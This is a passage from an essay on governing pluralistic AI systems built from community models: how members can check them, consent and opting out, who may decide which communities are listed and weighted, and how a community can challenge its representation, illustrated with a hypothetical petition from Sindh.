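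The judges should include members, because outsiders miss fakes that members notice. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, sometimes while pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges then read or listened to the descriptions and tried to tell real blind people from sighted pretenders. On a scale called d′, where zero is chance, blind judges scored 0.94, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around scored 0.68, and other sighted people scored 0.44. For a judge who favours neither answer, these scores mean being right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time. The specialists' lead over other sighted people could be due to chance, so professional contact with a community is a doubtful substitute for belonging to it. Even the blind judges were often wrong, so a check needs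 many answers and many judges.

Passing this test shows only that the model sounds right. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland tried to tell a language model from real people in 36 games. Only 47% of their final verdicts were correct, although the researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. A model can pass as a Finn while giving answers that few Finns would agree with, so a team should also compare the model's answers with members' survey answers, question by question. *Handle with CARE* (2026) found that models given information about a subreddit could match its overall tone, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers looked at reactions to individual posts.

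Insiders and outsiders should also rate the same answers separately, because averaging their ratings would hide where they disagree, which is the most useful information. An answer that outsiders find convincing but members reject is probably a stereotype. When members accept an answer that outsiders doubt, it may contain something outsiders don't know. Many existing evaluations can't make this distinction. Lin and Wei, for example, gave annotators a written profile of a subreddit and asked which of two replies fitted it better, a task that someone who has never visited the forum can do.

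As a last check, members should say where their community is divided, and the team should sample the model repeatedly to see whether both sides appear. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would require anyone simulating marginalised groups to state which variety the simulation cannot capture. They also want communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, because communities have little influence if they only comment on finished results.

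Luo and colleagues go further and count any divergence between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That is too strict when members contradict one another or describe what they ought to believe. If a church's members say they all oppose divorce but many have divorced, a model that differs from their reports may be right. The team should investigate the divergence and publish both the model's version and the members'.

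### Being in the pool and being heard

Even if members approve every comment their model writes, the final answer users read may leave those comments out. Only about 51% of the default pool's comments, or roughly three of the six per question, were reflected at all in the final answer. The Reddit models' comments were reflected more often than the news models'.

Even the 51% figure comes from a lenient measure. *Modular Pluralism* counted a comment as reflected if at least one sentence of the final answer followed from it, so a comment that made five points could lose four and still count. But the checking program may miss loose paraphrases, which would make the true figure higher, so 51% is a rough estimate.

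The researchers suspect the Reddit comments survived more often because they were more unusual. They found no significant bias against the left, centre or right. That is reassuring about political balance, but they do not report which points the main model dropped. If it regularly keeps a community's mildest argument and discards its main grievance, the coverage score will not show it.

Members should check the final answers as well as their community model's comments. The team can show them the two side by side, ask which important points disappeared, and publish how much was lost for each community. If a community's main point rarely reaches the final answer, that is a stronger reason to change the main model's instructions than to retrain the community's model.

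### Consent, opting out and unpaid work

Most people whose writing trains a language model never agreed to it. Ziems and colleagues note that many don't know their writing is used, and that the people whose data and labour the industry depends on are undervalued and poorly protected. A community model raises a further problem because it attributes opinions to these people as a group.

Indigenous data sovereignty, the most developed response, holds that Indigenous peoples have a collective right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous alliance published in 2019, summarise it as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Individual consent is not enough on this view, because one person's recordings or DNA can reveal things about the rest of the community.

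Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language and controls the recordings used to build it. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It refused to sell the recordings to an outside company. Under its licence, the broadcaster is guardian of the data, and any use must benefit Māori. Its tools transcribe speech and don't offer Māori opinions on contested questions, so they are a better precedent for governing a community model than for designing one.

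The case also shows the limits of refusal. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the web that included more than a thousand hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected, but their licence covered only their own recordings. Similarly, in 2024 a developer published a collection of a million posts from the social network Bluesky for machine learning. The developer withdrew it after users protested, but other people then published larger collections.

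A right to opt out helps only people who know about the model, and everyone else's silence counts as agreement. Asking people to opt in is more respectful but changes who is represented, because those who agree probably trust technology more than those who don't. Opting in is still the better rule for small or persecuted communities, and the team should report how the volunteers differ from other members. For professional journalism, an agreement with the publisher may be enough to use the text, but a newspaper can't consent to a model that represents its readers.

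Separate community models make withdrawal easier. The team can retrain one small model without a person's posts, or delete it if the whole community leaves, without changing the main model. But the main model may have been trained on the same posts. Deleting a community's model also shifts its influence to the other communities, so the system should tell users that the community has declined to take part, unless the notice would expose its members to harm.

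Taking part also takes members' time. Arsal and colleagues paid each blind judge $25 to assess 32 descriptions, so a similar check with 50 members would cost $1,250 in fees. That is cheap for a developer, but volunteers currently do much of this work. The burden is also heavier in small communities. A panel of 50 is one in 40 members of a community of 2,000, but one in 400,000 of a community of 20 million. If several companies build pools and retrain them every few months, the small community will soon tire of answering. Developers could reduce the burden by sharing one paid panel, consulting it only when a model has changed noticeably, and telling members what changed as a result of their last answers.

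### Who may refuse for a divided community

Refusal is simplest when a community has a government, but few communities in a typical pool have one. The Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, which applied on Navajo land even to members who might have wanted to take part.

Online forum moderators are usually unelected volunteers. In 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a subreddit with nearly four million members, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators asked the university to block publication of the results, and the researchers agreed not to publish them. The moderators were well placed to enforce the forum's rules, but they had no mandate from rape survivors or Black men.

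Sometimes a community's best-organised spokespeople are not members of it. Wang and colleagues cite autism, where relatives and carers have often campaigned for medical treatment while autistic people's preference for acceptance and accommodation was neglected. A team that asked only the largest charity for permission could easily get an answer that doesn't reflect what members want. Leaders who are members can mislead too. For example, a church hierarchy may refuse a model because it would reveal how many believers disagree with their leaders.

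A workable rule is to set different rights of refusal for people's writing, the community's name and descriptions of the community. Each person should be able to withdraw their own writing, whatever the community's leaders or majority think. Using the community's name should require support from a recognised body that members accept or, if there isn't one, from a varied panel of members. Any substantial objection should be shown next to the label. Nobody should be able to veto every description of a community, because journalists, critics and former members also have a legitimate interest in describing it.

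When a community remains divided over whether to have a model, the team can build one that represents only the members who want it. Suppose a church's leaders refuse a model and a few hundred dissenting members want one. The team can train a model on the dissenters' writing, with their agreement, and label it as the view of members who disagree with the leadership. It should not present the model as the voice of the church. The leaders can still object that the dissenters are wrong about doctrine, but the team is not claiming to represent anyone who refused.

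## Who should decide, and how the decision can be challenged

A community can approve every comment its model generates and still have no say over whether the community is on the list of those represented, what it is called or how much weight it gets. Those choices affect several communities, so no community can make them alone. Even a democratic vote on the list requires somebody to choose the voters first, and that choice can determine the result.

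### Why a vote cannot draw the first boundary

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) uses Northern Ireland as an example. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about a referendum held there or across the United Kingdom. The unionist could see it as giving a settlement democratic backing, while the nationalist would regard the borders that defined the electorate as a kind of gerrymandering.

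The same thing can happen with a pool. A little over a third of the people in the Pakistani province of Sindh live in Karachi. Suppose a team asks whether Karachi and the rest of the province should have separate models, and 20% of people in Karachi and 65% of people elsewhere want the split. If the whole province votes, the split fails with about 49%. If only the people outside Karachi vote, it passes with 65%. To choose between these electorates, the team must already have a view on whether Sindh is one community or two.

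Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, takes the name from Frederick Whelan, who argued in 1983 that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it cannot settle who is in the group. Handing the question to a second body doesn't help because, as Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, someone would then have to decide who sits on that body, and so on without end.

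When a company asks an assembly to list communities, the list may reflect how the company chose the members, however well they deliberate. Delegates invited from each province will probably list provinces, and clergy will probably list religions.

Some boundaries may still be better than others. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that each people may define itself, even if it excludes some inhabitants by race or sex. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that the American South was undemocratic towards the Black people it excluded, whatever its voters thought. Song builds on Dahl's reply, arguing that democracy includes values such as political equality, and that these values support using the territorial state as the unit of decision. This gives a national service a workable start, because everyone who lives in the country counts, but no single state covers the users of a company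 that serves 100 countries.

Miller's approach is more flexible because it separates three questions: where and to whom decisions apply (domain), who takes part in them (constituency), and which issues they cover (scope). Suppose a Pakistani assembly approves a pool and the company then launches the service in Bangladesh. Launching with the same pool and calling it democratically approved would leave a mismatch between the people who made the decision and the people it applies to. The company could fix this by inviting Bangladeshis to join the assembly, keeping the pool in Pakistan, or treating the assembly's decisions as covering only the Pakistani communities.

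### Giving everyone affected a say

The all-affected principle, the best-known attempt to identify the right voters, holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius illustrates its appeal with a Texan school board. Icelanders should have no say in the board's curriculum, but they should have a say in its choice of hair spray if the spray would damage the ozone layer.

Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle would entitle virtually everyone in the world to vote on everything. As Song explains, Goodin reasoned that whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is, which in turn depends on who makes it. To escape this circle, he included everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question that might arise.

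Choosing which communities to include in a pool involves the same circularity. Leaving out Sindhi speakers affects them, while including them reduces the weight of other communities, so the team cannot identify who is affected until it has drafted the list. People who never use the system are affected too. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39% of American voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The winners of those elections will also govern the other 61% and make decisions that affect people in many other countries.

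Giving people votes in proportion to their stake, an idea that Angell and Huseby examine, would make the principle more manageable but barely shrink the electorate. Song points out that Latin Americans could then deserve more say over American trade policy than Americans whom it hardly affects. In a pool, someone would also have to compare a small sect's large stake with a large church's small one before anyone could vote.

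Miller questions whether being affected by a decision creates a right to take part in it. Job applicants are entitled to fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee, however much they care about the appointment. Communities competing for weight are in much the same position, since each would gain by voting to enlarge its own share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "having a say" need not mean having a vote. For example, Canada could negotiate with the United States over acid rain without Canadians voting in American elections.

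A narrower rule gives votes only to people whom a decision binds. It hardly applies to an ordinary chatbot, which can't compel anyone. But if a ministry relies on a pool when writing regulations, the people who must obey those regulations have a much stronger claim to choose the communities.

Arrhenius accepts that nobody could assemble a new electorate for every decision, but he thinks the all-affected principle still works as an ideal for comparing practical procedures. The principle is most useful for a pool when applied this way, with the better procedure being the one that gives affected people more real influence, including those the designers forgot. Valentini goes further in *Who Should Decide?* and argues that the search for one general democratic principle is misguided. On either view, a team has good reason to give many more people the right to object than the right to decide.

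### Groups fixed in advance and groups that form themselves

Countries with deep ethnic or religious divisions have long had to decide which groups to recognise. Those that assign positions by group identity usually follow a power-sharing model called consociational democracy. As Stojanovic (2018) describes it, all significant groups share executive power, have some autonomy and receive public positions in proportion to their size, and minorities can veto decisions on issues vital to them. A pool with a fixed list of communities and a weight for each is similar.

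Arend Lijphart, the political scientist most associated with power-sharing, came to think that power-sharing systems should avoid naming the groups in advance. His *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993) contrasts Lebanon and Cyprus, which classified their groups formally and rigidly, with Malaysia, where ethnic parties formed flexible coalitions.

The weights given to communities are hard to correct later if the groups that benefit from them must agree to the change. Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian, the premiership for a Sunni Muslim and the post of speaker for a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christians for every five Muslims, based on a 1932 census that Lebanon has never repeated. By the time civil war began in 1975, Muslims were widely thought to be the majority. The agreement that helped end the war changed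 the parliamentary ratio to one to one, but the three offices stayed with the same three groups.

In Malaysia, parties representing Malays, Chinese and Indians formed an alliance in the 1950s and bargained over seats and offices. They later brought other parties into a larger coalition, the National Front, without having to rewrite a list of recognised groups. Lijphart judged that this had "obviously worked much better".

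Two or three countries are weak evidence, especially since Lebanon's neighbours also affected what happened there. Malaysia's groups did not form entirely on their own either, because its constitution defines who counts as Malay. But the argument against a fixed list doesn't depend much on these cases. A fixed list gives every group on it a reason to oppose adding others, and it leaves out people who belong to none of the groups.

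Lijphart prefers proportional representation, under which any group that wins enough votes gets seats. He notes that it is open to new minorities, such as environmental parties, and adjusts as groups grow or shrink. A pool could work similarly if the team published a rule by which any group could qualify and recalculated the weights from a new survey every two years.

But open rules favour people who are good at organising. Lijphart himself warns that political participation rises with status and income. A poor community of 5,000 may never collect enough signatures, so a team may need to reserve some places. New Zealand combines reserved places with open rules. It has had Māori seats in parliament since 1867, but voters of Māori descent choose whether to enrol for them, and since the 1990s the number of seats has depended on how many do.

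### Six possible deciders

At present the *developer* usually decides. This has advantages, because the developer knows which texts exist, can fix mistakes quickly and is legally responsible for the product. Disclosure improves this arrangement. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, proposes "value cards" that would record the choices behind a pluralistic system, partly to expose companies that use a superficial appeal to pluralism to hide a single set of values. But a company that publishes its list of communities still controls it. Mushkani points out that a model card, the standard information sheet for an AI model, may disclose a set of categories without showing that the people affected could revise them.

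An elected *state* has a mandate from the whole population, as well as a census and courts. But the people in office have a strong interest in how a model describes their opponents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Services able to sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A pool under these rules could not fully represent supporters of multi-party democracy, however many there were.

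The American government's order of July 2025 is much narrower and covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and suppliers can comply by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt. A pool with clearly labelled communities might comply easily. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government is deciding what counts as neutral as well as requiring neutrality.

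*Survey institutes* are the best qualified to say how large a group is and whether its members agree. They publish their methods and have reputations to protect. But they have no authority to decide which groups deserve a voice. Their standard categories also reflect what earlier clients paid to know, so an institute that has never asked about caste will not find a division by caste.

A *randomly selected assembly* is harder for a company or party to capture, and its members have time to hear evidence. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens considered the country's abortion law and recommended allowing abortion. The assembly's authority was clearly limited, since its recommendation took effect only after a referendum in 2018.

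A randomly selected assembly can easily include no one from a small community. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an assembly of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members. For a group that makes up 0.5%, the chance is about 61%. An assembly therefore needs to hear from communities that have no seat, so the organisers have to know that those communities exist.

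Communities themselves have the best claim to decide how a model describes them. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue for moving alignment (the process of fitting a model's behaviour to human values) away from large companies. They imagine communities training small add-ons that portray them in video games. Each community would license its add-on to game studios and could withdraw it from a story it disliked. A faction that disagreed could split off and train its own add-on, as "bankers for Bitcoin" do in their example when they leave the bankers.

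This solves part of the problem, because no other community has to agree. But it works only while the portrayals are separate. Once a system combines communities into one answer, each split means deciding how much weight the resulting communities get, and the bankers can't decide that for everyone else. Peter and Devlin also acknowledge that many communities lack the time, money or expertise to train a model.

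Users could choose their own pools, so nobody would impose a list on them. A Catholic nurse, for example, could consult Catholics and nurses. But most people would probably keep the default, so the developer would still decide for them. Those who did choose might pick only communities they already agreed with. A user-chosen pool also can't support claims about public opinion, since its reference population is whatever the user selected.

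Who should decide depends on how the system is used. In Peter and Devlin's second imaginary case, a chatbot that informs voters, they reject letting each party run its own model because that could leave voters in separate echo chambers. They want a public institution or trusted third party to oversee one system, with parties, citizens and independent monitors taking part. A pool that gives everyone a combined answer is closer to the voting chatbot, while one that answers from a perspective the user names is closer to the game.

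### Dividing the authority

Different bodies can make different decisions. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* presents COMAL, a framework that divides the analysis of a pluralistic system into criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. The paper argues that projects that move beyond the developer's own values can still fall short of democratic legitimacy. In a talk of the same title, Kasirzadeh places the question of what counts as a value in the first tier of decisions, before a developer consults anyone.

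Applied to a pool, the five parts suggest a division of labour:

| Part | Decision about the pool | Best placed to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Whether models represent opinions, moral values, interests or customs | The developer, who must state the system's purpose |
| Origin | Which communities are on the list | An assembly drawn from the reference population, after hearing petitions |
| Measurement | Which texts and surveys stand for each community | Survey specialists and members of the community |
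| Aggregation | How much each community weighs | Survey specialists for estimates of opinion; the assembly for any deliberate departure from population shares |
| Legitimacy | Whether the other four decisions were fair | A reviewer who depends on neither the developer nor the listed communities |

In Collective Constitutional AI, the public contributed to some of these parts but not the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, and they voted on one another's proposals through Polis. The project showed that a company can collect and combine such views. But Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own.

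There may have been good reasons for that, such as public principles that were vague or hard to train into a model. But the participants had no right to hear those reasons and no one to appeal to. Peter and Devlin therefore place the project at the consultative end of participation. Its participants were also all Americans, while people all over the world use Claude.

Participants who choose the categories can still lose influence when their judgments are aggregated. Mushkani describes a two-year project on images of public spaces in which 30 community organisations took part. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops condensed into six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. To train the model, the researchers used majority voting to turn judgments on several criteria into a single preference. Evaluators favoured the trained model's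 images more often than the original model's, but they often had no preference, which can't be recorded in a training target that always ranks one image above the other.

### What a better score can settle

When a community complains that a pool leaves it out, the natural technical fix is to add a model that represents it. The best direct evidence that this helps comes from *Modular Pluralism*, where adding an Asian model cut the pool's distance from survey answers by 5.2% for Japan and India, and adding an African model cut it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya.

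The researchers also report that each addition preserved the system's fit with unrelated countries. The gain is therefore less likely to have come simply from averaging seven models instead of six, which should have helped other countries too. But the gain did not bring Nigeria level with the United States. With the chat version of ChatGPT, the six-model pool's distance from the survey was 0.321 for Nigeria and 0.288 for the United States. A 6.7% reduction would lower Nigeria's distance to about 0.30, which is still higher than the US figure.

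Suppose a Kenyan association accepts these figures but still objects that nobody asked Kenyans whether "African" is a community they recognise, that the model learned from online posts that visitors may have written, and that a team in another country decided one model was enough for the continent. Reducing the model's distance from a survey can't answer these objections. The association might even want the model removed, which would make the average score for Nigeria and Kenya about 7% worse.

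Mushkani's distinction between outcome and procedural pluralism explains the mismatch. A system has outcome pluralism if its answers are varied or match a population, and procedural pluralism if the people affected have some power over its categories, evidence, weights and revision. A score measures outcomes within categories that someone has already chosen, and Mushkani worries that people may be able to challenge an answer but never the categories behind it.

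The authority to choose communities doesn't guarantee accurate models either. An assembly with a perfect mandate could list a community for which almost no text exists, and the resulting model might be very poor.

### A register and a right to a reply

Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, blames the lack of ways to challenge AI systems on values that developers define centrally and from the top down, and proposes letting communities define them instead. Whoever defines them, outsiders need to see the current choices before they can object. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of the algorithms their city governments use in 2020, and a pool could have a register of its communities. Each entry should include:

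- the label and the reason for including the community
- the texts, ratings or surveys that serve as its proxy, with their dates
- its weight in each mode, and the formula behind the weight
- its latest error against members' own answers, or a note that nobody has measured it
- who approved the entry, who disagreed and when the next review is due
- requests that the team rejected, with reasons

The last item matters because a list of successful communities doesn't show who tried to join and failed. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* also proposes a log for individual answers that records why the system used a particular perspective and whether anyone contested it.

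The right to object should be broad. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups for whom a system's decision materially affects their welfare, rights, institutional role, expert authority or duty to account to others. That includes members of a community, people whom its views target, a hospital that uses the pool and a regulator. A company that receives many complaints can group similar ones and answer them once. It should not require thousands of signatures, because small communities could not collect that many.

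An objection achieves little if nobody has to answer it. Mushkani distinguishes several levels of participation. People who are consulted can only give their views, while co-designers can influence the categories. People with delegated authority make a defined decision, and those with a veto or pause can stop a release. A right of appeal requires a named person to respond, and under binding review nothing can proceed until the review is finished. *Modular Pluralism* published its code and data, which makes the pool easy to inspect. But it names nobody who must answer an objection, which is normal for a research prototype but would be a serious gap in a public service.

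Deadlines matter too. For decades, US federal statistics classed people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white. The government decided against a separate category when it revised its standards in 1997, then added one in 2024. A 27-year wait would be unreasonable for a pool whose models are retrained every few months. Thirty days for the developer's reply and 60 more for an appeal would be demanding but realistic.

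The reviewer must be able to rule on the categories as well as on single answers. Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing appeals about Facebook and Instagram posts in 2020, can make binding rulings on whether a particular post stays up but can only advise on the underlying policy. If a pool's reviewer could rule only on single answers, a community could win the same complaint repeatedly without changing its label. The reviewer also needs to be independent of the communities already on the list, since they lose influence whenever another joins.

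Some reviews should start without a petition, because the communities with the worst models may be the least able to complain. Sensible triggers include a new census, a changed rating for a news outlet in the training data, an error above a published limit, and a new version of the main model. Detecting the last two requires asking the models the same questions regularly. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to query political chatbots daily or weekly and store the answers, since companies change their models often and outsiders can't recover a model's past answers.

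It must be as easy to remove a model from the pool as to add one. Otherwise the pool will only grow, and each new model will reduce the weight of the others. A review may find grounds for removal, for example that two models are nearly identical, a forum has closed, a group's members have rejected their model, or a group no longer passes the rules on harm. After any removal, the team should publish how the model's weight was redistributed.

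All this takes money and time, and the evidence that it works is weak. Mushkani's audit, which is still untested, grades each safeguard as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and records disagreements between auditors. Keeping such a record is cheap, and it would at least stop a company from describing a workshop as sharing power.

### One challenge from petition to outcome

Suppose a company runs a pool for a public information service in Pakistan. Its register has one entry for Sindh, weighted at 23%, the province's share of the national population. The proxy for Sindh is the text of two Karachi newspapers. On whether growth should come before the environment, the Sindh model contributes an estimate of 62% support for growth.

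An association of fishers and farmers from outside Karachi files a petition. It argues that the newspapers rarely cover its members or print their views. It asks for a separate model of Sindhi speakers and the right to approve any later change. Within ten days, the company accepts that the association has standing, because its members live in the province named in the label.

The company then commissions a survey of 400 people in Karachi and 400 elsewhere in Sindh. In Karachi, 60% put growth first, so the model is close. Outside the city, only 38% do. The 22-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

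On day 30 the company offers to add a "rural Sindh" model with the same weight as the existing one. The association appeals because many people outside Karachi live in cities such as Hyderabad and Sukkur, so "rural" is wrong. The offer also keeps the name of the whole province on the model based on Karachi newspapers. A group from Punjab objects that two Sindh models at full weight would give the province twice its proper influence.

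A panel of three independent reviewers hears all sides. Its hardest question is whether to divide Sindh by place or by language, since many Sindhi speakers live in Karachi and many Urdu speakers live outside it. The panel chooses place for estimates of public opinion, because the census counts each resident in exactly one place. It also orders a Sindhi-language model for users who ask for that perspective by name. One reviewer dissents, arguing that language divides people more than place does on questions of provincial power, and the register includes her reasons.

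On day 90 the panel orders these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sindh | Karachi press; Sindh outside Karachi |
| Proxy | Two Karachi newspapers | The same newspapers; Sindhi and Urdu texts by residents elsewhere, used with their agreement |
| Weight in opinion estimates | 23% | 8%; 15% |
| Support for growth first | 62% | 62%; 44% |
| Combined figure for the province | 62% | 50% |
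| Survey figure for the province | 46% | 46% |

The company changes the old label at once and tells users that most of Sindh has no model yet. The new model takes another three months. It overestimates support for growth by six points, but the error for the whole province falls from 16 points to about five. The national estimate drops by nearly three points. The old "Sindh" entry moves to a list of removed communities, with the petition attached, and the panel schedules a review in two years or at the next census, whichever comes first.

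The association gets part of the power it asked for. It can nominate members to the group that checks the new model, and that group can delay a new version for 30 days while the company answers the group's objections. The panel refuses the association a veto over the model's weight, because a larger share for one part of Pakistan means a smaller share for everyone else.
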